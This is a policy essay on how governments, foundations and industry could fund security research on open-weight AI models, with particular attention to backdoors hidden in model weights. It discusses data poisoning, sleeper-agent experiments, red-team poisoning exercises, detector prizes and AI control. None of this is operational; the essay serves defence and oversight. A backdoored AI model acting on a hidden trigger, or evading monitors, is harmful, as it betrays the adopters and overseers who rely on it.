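Flaws in a model's weights are harder to find than flaws in source code. Once Freund had raised the alarm about xz, other programmers could take the code apart and work out what it did. The attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, so even published software can be hard to read in full, but weights are much harder. A backdoor in the weights also wouldn't cause a delay like the slow login that made Freund suspicious, because changing the values of the weights doesn't change the amount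 of arithmetic a model performs. Fist (2025) told a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* that there was no good way to detect backdoors in AI models. Microsoft's scanner has since made some progress on small models. Fist wanted the government to extend a research programme on open-source security to the particular problems of open AI models, which makes sense if researchers lack a method and not just time.

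The biggest difference between open-source software and open-weight models is how they are repaired. Programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a few lines that checked the length of the message. An outsider could propose such a fix, and OpenSSL's maintainers could read it before accepting it. Outsiders can't fix one of Z.ai's GLM models by sending the company a few corrected weights. Z.ai might have to retrain the model, using data and processors that outsiders don't have, so a grant that would pay for a repair to software may pay only for a warning about a model. A fund for models should therefore also pay to get that warning to adopters and to test models they could switch to.

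Getting fixes to users is a problem for both open-source software and open-weight models. One corrected version of a library can serve every user, but only if they install it. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, says that two-thirds of Node.js users rely on outdated versions. Log4j's users had trouble even finding their copies. The problem is worse for adopters of open-weight models because each fine-tuned or quantised copy needs a separate replacement.

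Security work on software also tends to stay useful for longer than work on models. The FreeBSD grant was $137,500, slightly more than the $116,800 estimated earlier for fuller testing of one model version. FreeBSD's developers build each release on the last, so repairs carry over. An AI developer may train its next model from scratch, and the tester then has to repeat much of the work. Testing four versions a year would cost about $467,000 by the same estimate. A funder of model testing would need a recurring budget from the start, and would do well to spend part of it on tools that make later tests cheaper.

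Alpha-Omega's strongest lesson is that paying a trusted person to make security their job achieves more than occasional audits. This is harder to apply to AI models because many have no independent community that could employ such a person. A fund backed by American technology companies is unlikely to place an engineer inside Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It could instead pay an engineer at a university or non-profit to test each GLM release and warn its users, though that engineer would have no power to change the models.

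The sites that distribute models are also worth funding. Homebrew's signed records protect people who install any of its packages, and similar records on Hugging Face could help adopters tell an authentic GLM file from an altered copy. But Homebrew is a volunteer project, while Hugging Face is a company that NVIDIA expects to buy, so a public or charitable funder would have to ask why NVIDIA shouldn't pay for the work.

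François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the makers of AI safety tools often duplicate one another's work and produce tools that don't work together. More grants could make this worse if the tools don't use common formats. Software funders have also learned to budget for the people who receive the findings. Drupal's volunteers, for example, needed help with reports from AI tools. If a model scanner produced thousands of alarms, someone would have to investigate those too.

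Waiting for a crisis would be an even worse way to fund research on models than on open-source software. Thirteen companies agreed to pay after Heartbleed because anyone could test a server and see the leak. A bank that loses money through a backdoored model might find only the insecure code the model wrote and assume it was an ordinary mistake. Companies may never agree to fund research on models if there is no flaw that everyone can see.

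## How could governments and foundations pay for the research?

A government or foundation can pay for security research before any company sees a reason to. Two American proposals explain how a government might fund research on backdoors. Both deal with the most advanced AI systems, open or closed, so only part of the work would help a bank that downloads a GLM model.

### A $250 million AI Security Office

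Miyazono's essay *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, published in August 2025 by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a new US government body, the AI Security Office, with $250 million for a pilot. The Defense and Commerce departments would create the office by signing an agreement. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions of dollars over several years.

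The office would have fewer than 200 staff and would contract out about 80 per cent of the work. A deputy director from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would choose red teams to attack AI systems and blue teams to defend them. The approach is modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which government hackers used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and civilian infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and led to a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

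Miyazono argues that nobody else has both the motive and the resources to prevent backdoors:

- AI companies are racing to improve their models' capabilities, and their best security specialists are too thinly spread for each company to build its own tools.
- Non-profits are too small because they depend on philanthropy.
- The Commerce Department's testing centre may lack the money and flexibility for basic research. IARPA's TrojAI programme was working on "exactly the right problem", but on too small a scale and without close ties to the leading AI companies.

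The point about companies is a good reason to build one shared set of tools, but an existing agency could also pay for that. Miyazono answers that a new office would avoid the bureaucracy of existing agencies. The point about non-profits is weaker now, because the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", according to a later IFP call for proposals. Miyazono also wrote that there was no known way to detect this kind of attack, but Microsoft has since published its scanner for small models.

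Sixty days after the agreement, the office would sign 14 contracts of $10 million and three of $15 million. The $10 million contracts would fund two teams on each of seven tasks. The table groups these tasks, and its last row shows what would remain of the $250 million.

| Work | Contracts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of known ways to attack and defend AI systems | 4 | $40 million |
| Attempts to poison training data, and to detect or prevent the poisoning | 4 | $40 million |
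| Attempts to break into AI companies, and security advice for those companies | 4 | $40 million |
| Forecasts of how civilian and military systems will use AI, and of the resulting weaknesses | 2 | $20 million |
| Secure computing clusters and prototype data centres | 3 | $45 million |
| Staff, later contracts and everything else | | $65 million |

Only two of these contracts, worth a combined $20 million, would pay teams to detect or prevent poisoning. That is 8 per cent of the budget, but more than 300 times the Open Philanthropy grant for research on backdoors. Miyazono would judge the pilot by the quality of its surveys and forecasts, the success of the poisoning attempts and the value of the exercise, but none of these would show whether adopters had become safer.

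The timetable could favour firms that already work for the government. The office would ask for proposals on day 30 and sign contracts on day 60 under Other Transaction Authority, which lets agencies avoid the normal purchasing rules. A large defence contractor could respond in 30 days more easily than a university group. Miyazono also suggests limiting the red teams to a small number of respected security firms, though they would recruit unconventional hackers. The possible blue teams include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though the pilot is meant to evaluate leading AI companies. Hiring two teams for each task would preserve some competition, and the Defense Department's inspector general could order audits. Publishing both teams' results on the same test would be a stronger check, because outsiders could see whether the office had chosen well.

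### What Banerjee and Aarne recommend

Banerjee and Aarne would rely more on existing agencies. They argue that companies can't match foreign intelligence services on their own, whereas the US government has decades of experience countering such services. It can also reward secure developers through the contracts it awards. They don't estimate the cost of the four recommendations.

Banerjee and Aarne would start with government-led attack exercises, split into two parts because few teams are expert in both espionage and machine learning. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's networks and training data. Specialist firms would assume that an attacker already had access and try to poison a model, using a copy of the training system because damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The attackers would begin with every advantage and lose some in each round,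 which would show how much protection is enough to stop them. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the exercises could be compulsory for AI companies with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to run such an exercise for poison planted in a model's initial training data, because later training might remove it.

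Next, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect a developer against about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million. The middle level would protect against about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for several years with nearly $1 billion. NIST would write the highest level last, once the necessary technology was ready.

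The Department of Homeland Security would also set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which AI developers, data-centre companies and security agencies could warn one another about attacks. Existing protections from competition law may not cover rivals that exchange information about data poisoning, so Banerjee and Aarne want the department to create an explicit legal protection for these exchanges.

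Finally, research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA would hire three programme managers. One would fund ways to detect subverted models, another secure infrastructure for training and running models, and the third AI control, which means getting useful work from a model without trusting it. Some managers could work part-time, one or two days a week, because many of the best researchers can't leave their main jobs. Hiring three people is a much smaller first step than creating an office of 200, although the programmes they ran could become just as expensive.

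### What adopters would get

Banerjee and Aarne limit their security requirements to the most advanced models, and Miyazono wants to protect American ones. Many open-weight models are behind the frontier, foreign or both. The table compares what the proposed work would do for adopters of an American open-weight model and adopters of a Chinese GLM model.

| Proposed work | American open-weight model | GLM model |
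|---|---|---|
| Backdoor detectors | Helps if the government publishes them | Helps if the government publishes them |
| Tools for filtering training data | Help if the developer uses them | Help only if Z.ai uses them |
| Attack exercises at AI companies | Help if a participating company trained the model | No help |
| Standards for showing that nobody has altered the weights | Help if the developer follows them | Help only if Z.ai follows them |
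| Protecting weights from theft | No help after release | No help after release |
| Threat information shared among developers and agencies | Helps only if members can warn adopters | Helps only if members can warn adopters |
| AI control | Helps | Helps |

Research on detection and control would help the most adopters. Z.ai is unlikely to let American intelligence agencies attack its network, but anyone can run a detector on the GLM weights. A bank can also monitor a model and limit what it may do, whoever trained it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on further training that would override a backdoor even if no one has found its trigger. An adopter with the weights could apply such a method itself, although the *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest inventing one will be hard.

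Secrecy could keep useful results from adopters. Miyazono's office would complete classified surveys by day 150 and publish summaries by day 180. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of the attack exercises and share anonymised lessons with the companies that took part. Such secrecy is reasonable for a weakness in one company's network, because that company can fix it alone, but when downloaded weights have a flaw, each adopter has to replace its own copy. A government contract could require publication of detectors and the names and hashes of unsafe models by a fixed date, while letting the government withhold triggers and attack methods.

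Proposals specific to open weights have focused more on release decisions. Özcan and colleagues suggest a tiered system in which developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they could manage the risks. They assign some responsibility to funders and investors, and want governments to invest in safeguards. Their main concern is misuse, but developers that had to produce evidence before release might also find flaws that threaten adopters. Fist's suggestion to Congress, to extend a research programme on open-source security to open models, is closer to what adopters need.

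Adding open-weight models to Miyazono's pilot would be fairly cheap. At the earlier estimate of $116,800 per round of fuller testing, one more $10 million contract would pay for 85 rounds, enough to test four new versions from each of 21 model families in one year.

### What the US government has done since

IFP's call for proposals lists several ideas from the same collection that have gained support, including one that inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme. The AI Security Office isn't on the list.

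President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025, but progress has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that discussions were still under way in February 2026 and that Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew of no completion date. Some people in the field question whether the country needs a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing ones. IT-ISAC has an interest in the matter because it is one of them, but its approach might be better for adopters. A bank may already belong to the financial industry's centre, whereas the AI-ISAC that Banerjee and Aarne describe would not include banks or hospitals.

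The government moved faster on software flaws found with AI. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes one result, Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Engineers from government and industry check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and help to fix them. The project is also meant to stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws.

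Gold Eagle resembles the shared testing that adopters lack, but it deals with code. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle's work as finding, checking, disclosing and repairing software vulnerabilities. The group could help with a flaw in software such as vLLM, but a backdoor in a model's weights seems to be outside its scope. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that, according to the White House's cyber director, the group includes developers of open-source AI models, but this doesn't mean that it tests those models.

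Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its report could lead to standards like those Banerjee and Aarne want. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the group have left out CISA, and that experts think the group could therefore struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and power companies are among the organisations that would most need to hear about an unsafe model.

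### Who loses if the research fails?

A funder can pay for effort, as with a grant, or only for results, as with a prize. The choice determines who loses money when the research fails and how precisely the funder has to define success.

| Way of paying | Who bears the cost of failure? | What must be measurable? | Research it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Little in advance, so the funder judges the plan and the people | New ideas with uncertain results |
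| Contract | Mostly the funder, or the contractor if the price depends on delivery | Agreed work, such as a list of tested files | Repeated scans and audits |
| Public laboratory | Taxpayers | Little in advance, but the public can judge what it publishes | Long-term testing and fair comparisons |
| Computing allocation | The funder loses processor time and the researchers lose their own | Processor hours, and whether the results appear | Tampering evaluations and work on large models |
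| Prize | The entrants | A clear condition for winning | Detectors that organisers can test |
| Flaw bounty | The people searching | Whether a reported flaw is real and new | Triggers and other flaws in popular models |
| Advance purchase commitment | The supplier, until its product meets the standard | Quality and quantity | Tools for regular testing |

Grants suit researchers who have a promising idea but can't guarantee a result. IFP says traditional grants move too slowly and often reward the wrong things, and it expects AI agents to flood funders with mediocre applications. IFP's own process starts with a pitch of 200 to 400 words. It pays authors $10,000 for a published plan and introduces them to philanthropic funders. Applicants must explain why the market won't solve the problem fast enough, which should reduce the risk of paying for work that a company would have done anyway.

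A foundation can also buy research that already exists. IFP reports that one of its proposals led to a philanthropic fund that will buy technical documents from biotechnology companies. A foundation could similarly pay a security vendor for the right to publish a report that the vendor has been selling to clients, perhaps after the first year of sales. The foundation could check the report's quality first and would not risk paying for research that fails.

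Contracts are better for the routine scanning that nobody seems to fund. The funder can specify which files the contractor must test and when it must publish the results. The funder should pay the same for clean results as for alarming ones, so that the contractor has no reason to look for alarming ones.

A public laboratory can do similar work without negotiating a new contract each time, and can keep its specialists for years. But it depends on its government for money and permission to publish. The US testing centre CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that a White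 House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more money. The immediate loss for adopters is the end of publication, because a test is no longer a public good if its results stay inside the government. A law requiring the centre to publish its results by a deadline would offer more protection than a larger budget.

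Computing allocations are most useful when computing is the main expense. By the earlier estimates, it makes up 85 per cent of the cost of a tampering evaluation but only 37 per cent of the cost of basic behavioural tests, so an adopter with free computing would still pay for most of the behavioural testing. Like the credits that AI companies have given to open-source projects, an allocation can't be used to pay salaries.

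### A $5 million prize

Suppose a foundation offers $5 million for a backdoor detector that works on models with more than 100 billion parameters. There is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will win, all entrants have the same chance, and taking part costs each team $0.8 million. If n teams enter, each can expect to win on average

0.5 × $5 million ÷ n = $2.5 million ÷ n

With three teams, this comes to about $833,000 each, slightly more than the cost. With four, it falls to $625,000, so at most three teams have reason to enter.

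The foundation would pay $2.5 million on average, close to the $2.4 million it would cost to hire all three teams. But if everyone failed, the teams would lose the $2.4 million they had spent, and the foundation would pay nothing. Each team would risk $800,000 for a one-in-six chance of winning and an average profit of only $33,000. Microsoft could take that risk, but most university groups couldn't.

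Paying part of each team's costs in advance would make entry easier. If the foundation gave every team $400,000, up to six would have reason to enter, and the foundation's average cost would rise to $4.9 million. The extra teams would be useful only if they tried different methods. If all the teams tried the same one, the chance of success would stay at 50 per cent and a single team would be enough. If the teams' chances were independent, and three teams had a 50 per cent chance between them, six would have a 75 per cent chance, and the foundation would be more likely to have to pay the prize.

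The prize rules need to distinguish a good detector from a lucky one. Organisers could test each entry on 50 backdoored and 100 clean models that the teams hadn't seen, and require it to find at least 45 of the backdoors with no more than one false alarm. A detector that flags 5 per cent of clean models on average would have only about a 4 per cent chance of meeting the false-alarm limit. Entrants might still tailor their detectors to the kinds of backdoors they expect the organisers to plant. A second prize for attackers would make that harder. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes experiments with a suitable rule, under which attackers win if their poisoned model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use.

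Contests can also find capable people outside the usual contractors. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise organised by the non-profit Humane Intelligence and an unnamed part of the US government. Participants drawn from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier NIST exercise attacked products from four companies that had applied to take part. With open-weight models, organisers could choose the most widely used ones without waiting for their developers to volunteer.

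A prize can also displace private spending. If Microsoft's existing scanner could win, the foundation might pay $5 million for something Microsoft had already built and publicly described. The prize should therefore require more than current detectors can do, which is why the target in the example involves models several times larger than those Microsoft tested. The winner should also have to publish working code.

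### Bounties and purchase commitments

A flaw bounty pays anyone who reports a real flaw. Bounties work well for jailbreaks and agent hijacking, because the organiser can repeat the attack and see whether it works. They would also work for a backdoor once someone had found the trigger. But they pay nothing for a search that finds no flaw, so adopters wouldn't know whether anyone had checked a particular model.

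A bounty for rare backdoors would also have to be large to cover the cost of searching. At $100 per scan and $2,000 to investigate each alarm, the host in the earlier example would spend about $1.2 million to search its 10,000 models, or nearly $140,000 for each backdoor found.

A bounty that large would tempt people to cheat. Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor for less than $100, so a fraudster could upload a poisoned model and have an accomplice report the trigger to collect the reward. The organiser could limit the bounty to models that were already in wide use when it announced the offer. That would leave out many quantised and fine-tuned models that adopters download, so a funder would need contracts to cover those.

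In an advance purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a set amount of a product at a set price if someone develops it to an agreed standard. Governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines this way. For open-weight models, a foundation might promise to buy 40 rounds of fuller testing at $150,000 each, or $6 million in total, with all results published. At a cost of $116,800 per round, a laboratory that did all 40 would have about $1.3 million left to cover developing its tools. If its methods stopped working on new models after 20 rounds, it would have only half as much. The laboratory therefore has a reason to keep its tools up to date, whereas a prize winner can stop work after collecting the money.

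The foundation would have to check that the laboratory did the work, since an honest laboratory would usually report finding nothing. The foundation could secretly include five models with known backdoors among those to be scanned and require the laboratory to catch at least four. A laboratory whose detector finds 88 per cent of backdoors would pass about 89 per cent of the time, but only about 12 per cent of the time if it skipped half its scans. A foundation can set aside the $6 million at the start, but a government that approves its budget every year may struggle to make a promise that suppliers believe.

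### Why should one country pay?

Most of these arrangements would produce research that people could use anywhere. American taxpayers might object to paying for a scanner that protects banks in Germany and China. If Americans received 40 per cent of the benefit, a government that considered only their interests would fund much less research than would be best for everyone, like the large firm in the earlier example.

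This could leave too little research worldwide, but it doesn't mean a country should spend nothing. Coinbase runs Chinese models, so American money spent on testing them protects an American company and its customers. Focusing only on American models, as Miyazono proposes, would miss those benefits. Britain already spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does on CAISI, even though British work on poisoning and data filtering is available to everyone.

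Foundations don't have to favour one country's residents, and the largest could fund this research with a small share of their money. Testing four versions a year from each of ten model families would cost about $4.7 million, less than 0.02 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's commitment, but IFP doesn't report that any of that money is going to such tests. A foundation linked to a company that sells closed models would also need someone independent to choose which open models to test and to publish the results.

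Funding laboratories in more than one country could also make the findings more credible. A European hospital might doubt an American agency's warning about a Chinese model, and a Chinese hospital would have more reason to doubt it. If British and American laboratories ran the same public test on the same model file and got the same result, both hospitals would have better grounds to act on it.

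## How could the organisations that benefit pay together?

Taxpayers and donors fund grants and prizes, and many of them never use an open-weight model. The adopters, hosts and developers that gain from security research could instead pay for it, either by agreement or because the law requires them to. People have proposed some of these arrangements for open-weight models and others only for public goods in general.

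### Consortium dues

Suppose a security scanner costs $1 million to build and 200 firms each value it at $20,000. If all 200 join a consortium, dues of $5,000 each cover the cost. But if the consortium publishes the scanner, a firm that resigns saves $5,000 and can still use it. The consortium can discourage resignations by limiting the scanner to members, but then a clinic that values it at $3,000 won't get it, because the dues are more than it's worth to the clinic.

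A consortium can also publish its research and charge for other things, such as help interpreting results or a vote on which models to test next. Or it can give members the results early. A three-month delay for everyone else does little harm when the result is a new scanner, but it could do a lot of harm when the result is a warning about a backdoor.

Existing groups differ in how much they share with outsiders. NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance publishes tools that anyone can use. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google signed the open letter defending open-weight models but didn't join the alliance. Google can still use the tools it publishes. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which searches critical infrastructure for software flaws, is closer to a club. Its members get exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model, according to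 the commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Competition law makes exclusive clubs riskier. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis arguing that Glasswing could violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade in the United States. It adds that the US government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and has not replaced them. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a separate US law on cooperative research gives joint ventures partial protection. That piece is about agreements to slow AI development, which are legally riskier than building a scanner together. A consortium that publishes its scanner and admits any firm willing to pay probably faces little antitrust risk, but it is also the easiest kind for firms to leave.

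### Pledges that count only if enough arrive

An assurance contract collects pledges but takes the money only if they reach a threshold. For the same $1 million scanner, an organiser could ask each firm to pledge $8,000 and set the threshold at 125 pledges, which would cover the full cost. If only 124 firms pledge, nobody pays, so no firm can lose $8,000 on a scanner that never gets built.

A firm may still decide not to pledge. The table shows its gain, which is the scanner's $20,000 value minus anything the firm pays. The last column adds a bonus that the organiser gives to everyone who pledged if the pledges don't reach the threshold.

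| Pledges from the other 199 firms | The firm holds back | The firm pledges | The firm pledges, with a $1,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 or fewer | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Exactly 124 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 125 or more | $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Without a bonus, pledging helps the firm only if exactly 124 others pledge. Suppose the firm sees a 5 per cent chance of that, and a 50 per cent chance that at least 125 others will pledge. Weighted by those chances, pledging gains the firm $600 in the first case and costs it $4,000 in the second, so it does not pledge.

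The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the bonus in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). He separates two reasons a firm may refuse to pay: it fears that others won't pay, or it hopes that they will. An ordinary assurance contract removes the risk of wasting money, but if all the firms expect the campaign to fail, even the small trouble of signing a pledge puts them off, and it does fail. The bonus gives a firm that expects failure a reason to pledge, so a situation in which nobody pledges can't last.

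The bonus doesn't change the last row of the table, where the firm does better by letting others pay. Tabarrok proves that pledging is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, in two cases. The first is when the contract needs every firm to pledge. The organiser could invite only 125 firms and promise to cancel the project unless all of them pledge. No firm could then free ride on the other 124, but the project would be cancelled if a single firm overlooked the email. The firms would also have to believe that the organiser wouldn't replace a missing firm with a 126th. The second case is when the organiser can stop non-payers from using the scanner, which would make the scanner a club good.

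With 200 firms and a threshold of 125, whether a firm pledges depends largely on what it expects the others to do. The next table shows the case where firms can't coordinate and each pledges with the same probability, the one that makes pledging and holding back equally attractive.

| Bonus | Chance that each firm pledges | Chance of reaching 125 pledges | Average cost of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
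| None | 51% | Less than 0.1% | $0 |
| $1,000 | 59% | 18% | $96,000 |
| $8,000 | 63% | 55% | $430,000 |

The bonus works, but somebody has to pay for it. Tabarrok's formula gives the organiser's average income after bonuses as the value of the scanner to one firm, times the threshold, times the probability of getting exactly that many pledges. Here that is at most about $146,000. With the $8,000 bonus, the organiser has a 55 per cent chance of having to build the scanner, so it would spend $550,000 on average and need about $405,000 of that from elsewhere. A foundation that covered the difference would pay roughly $735,000 per scanner built, about a quarter less than buying one outright.

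Adding firms raises the maximum income by less than it raises the scanner's total value. With 800 firms and a threshold of 500, the scanner would be worth four times as much in total, but the maximum income would only double, because hitting the threshold exactly becomes less likely. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues more generally that when valuations are uncertain, the organiser's profit grows only with the square root of the number of beneficiaries. Its writer doubts that these contracts can raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. This is a serious problem for security research, since few adopters know what a scanner is worth to them.

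Laboratory experiments have been more encouraging. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put people in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to fund projects costing 300 experimental dollars. Each project was worth between 20 and 100 to each person, who knew only their own figure. A 20 per cent bonus on pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half compared with no bonus. Paying the bonus on all pledges also helped, but it caused a last-second rush in which some campaigns failed and cost the organiser more in bonuses.

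Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a project needed several owners to sell their assets, and owners could earn more by holding out. By the second half of the sessions, groups offered a bonus met the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one. Tabarrok co-writes the Marginal Revolution blog and co-authored the 2021 study, so he has an interest in the idea's success. In the blog's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he limits his claim to "some types of public goods".

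Firms may also learn something about a project from the offer of a bonus. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. A bank that can't judge a proposed scanner might take the offer as a good sign, but it shows only that the organisers expect to raise the money, not that they expect the scanner to work.

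These are proposals for public goods in general. They suit a scanner with a fixed price better than monthly testing, which would need a new campaign every time the money ran out.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a way to match contributions that favours projects with many supporters. If contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, it receives

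F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose 100 hospitals each give $100 to have a model tested. The square root of 100 is 10, so the roots add up to 1,000, and the project receives the square of that sum, $1,000,000. The hospitals supply $10,000 of this, and a matching fund supplies the other $990,000. If one bank gives $10,000 alone, the root is 100, so the project receives only the bank's $10,000, with no match.

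In theory, this formula produces the best amount of a public good. A contributor keeps giving until its last dollar brings it one dollar of benefit. Under the formula, that happens when its marginal benefit from the project's funding equals √cᵢ divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. These fractions add up to 1 across all contributors, which satisfies Samuelson's condition.

In the earlier example of 100 equal firms, each firm would give $1,000 and the project would receive the ideal $10 million. The firms' gifts make up only 1 per cent of that, so a sponsor's matching fund has to cover the other $9.9 million. Quadratic funding is therefore mainly a way to decide how to spend a sponsor's money, and it raises very little itself. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that for widely supported goods, the gifts mostly show what people want.

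A tax of $99,000 on each of the same firms could fund the match. But a firm that realises it will pay 1 per cent of any match has less reason to give. If all 100 firms take this into account, total funding falls to about $2.5 million, which is still far more than the $1,000 they would spend without the scheme.

A foundation could pay the match instead, but its budget is limited. Buterin and colleagues suggest multiplying the match by a fraction, α, that the sponsor chooses. If α is 0.1, the match for the hospitals' gifts falls from $990,000 to $99,000. The hospitals would also have less reason to give, so the project might get even less.

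Contributors can cheat by working together. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) works through a case in which two people back each other's projects. If two laboratories each have $10,000 and split it equally between their own project and the other's, each project receives (√5,000 + √5,000)² = $20,000. Each laboratory doubles its money at the sponsor's expense, whether or not its research is any good. If one laboratory breaks the deal and gives nothing to its partner's project, the partner is left with $5,000, so the two have to trust each other. A limited matching fund also makes collusion less profitable, because the money runs out.

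False identities are even more profitable because they require no partner. A security vendor that split $10,000 among 100 shell companies could collect the full $990,000. Buterin and colleagues assume that the organiser can tell contributors apart, which would take some effort with companies. A bank might have 50 genuine subsidiaries, and the organiser would have to decide whether to count them as one contributor or 50.

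Buterin and colleagues mention open-source software as a possible use, but not open-weight models. The scheme could help small adopters, since 100 clinics with little money could direct a large grant towards the model they use. But it would favour models that people already worry about, so a trusted model with an unknown backdoor would attract few gifts.

### A levy on hosts or large adopters

A levy ends free riding, because everyone it covers has to pay. Ranchers in the United States, for example, pay $1 into a common fund for each animal they sell. The fund supports research, but much of the money goes on advertising beef. If hosts controlled a similar fund, they might also choose to spend the money on reassuring customers rather than on testing the models they sell.

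None of the proposals discussed here includes a levy for open-weight models, but a rough example shows how one might work. If hosts earned $2 billion a year from running these models, a levy of 0.5 per cent would raise $10 million. Competing hosts would probably pass most of it on, so a customer spending $100,000 a year might pay up to $500 more. At Capgemini's average prices, tokens that cost $1 from a closed model cost about 13 cents from an open-weight one. The levy would add less than a tenth of a cent to that, so few customers would switch to closed models because of it.

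Firms that run models on their own hardware wouldn't pay under this scheme, so Revolut, which has its own deployment of GLM, would benefit from the research without contributing. A government could instead charge the 1,000 largest adopters $10,000 each, which would also raise $10 million and would spare small hospitals and start-ups. It would then need adopters to declare which models they run.

A levy on revenue wouldn't apply to free releases, whereas a fee for each upload could deter students and hobbyists. The government could also require the fund to publish all its results, since its funding wouldn't depend on withholding them from non-payers.

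### Requiring a test

Several proposals for compulsory testing would cover open-weight models. MacCarthy wants Congress to make risk assessment before release permanent and mandatory, whether or not a company publishes its model's weights. NTIA recommended that the US government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to the commentary *Cui Bono*.

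The developer would normally pay for such a test. A company that also sells access through an API can recover the $116,800 from its customers, but a university that gives its model away can't, and might not release it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable because a fixed testing cost burdens a small developer more than it burdens Anthropic.

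Exempting less capable models would protect small developers, but it would leave out many models that adopters use. A clinic may run a small model because it fits on a single computer, and someone could have planted a backdoor in it.

The law could instead apply to sales. A host that charges for access to a model, or a company that sells software containing one, would need a recent test of the exact file. Anyone could still publish weights for free. Each seller would have a reason to wait for another to pay for the test, so the law would need a rule for sharing the cost. European chemicals law already requires companies that register the same substance to submit their data jointly and split the cost fairly. If 20 companies sold products based on the same GLM file, each would pay $5,840 towards a $116,800 test.

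A government can also require tests only for the models it buys. Taxpayers would then pay for the tests through higher prices. The test would add about 1 per cent to a $10 million contract but 58 per cent to a $200,000 one. Small suppliers would therefore suffer unless they could reuse an existing result or the government did the testing.

None of these rules automatically makes test results public. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish even the framework for its voluntary reviews. If a regulator doesn't publish the results it receives, adopters learn only that the model was allowed on the market. Casper and colleagues argue that openness about methods and evaluations, as well as weights, will be key to managing the risks. As with the government contracts discussed earlier, a law could require publication of everything except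 details that would help attackers.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the developer charges for the model.

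The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't generally oblige them to publish their full test results. A bank using a smaller open model may receive less documentation than the developer of a closed model would have to provide.

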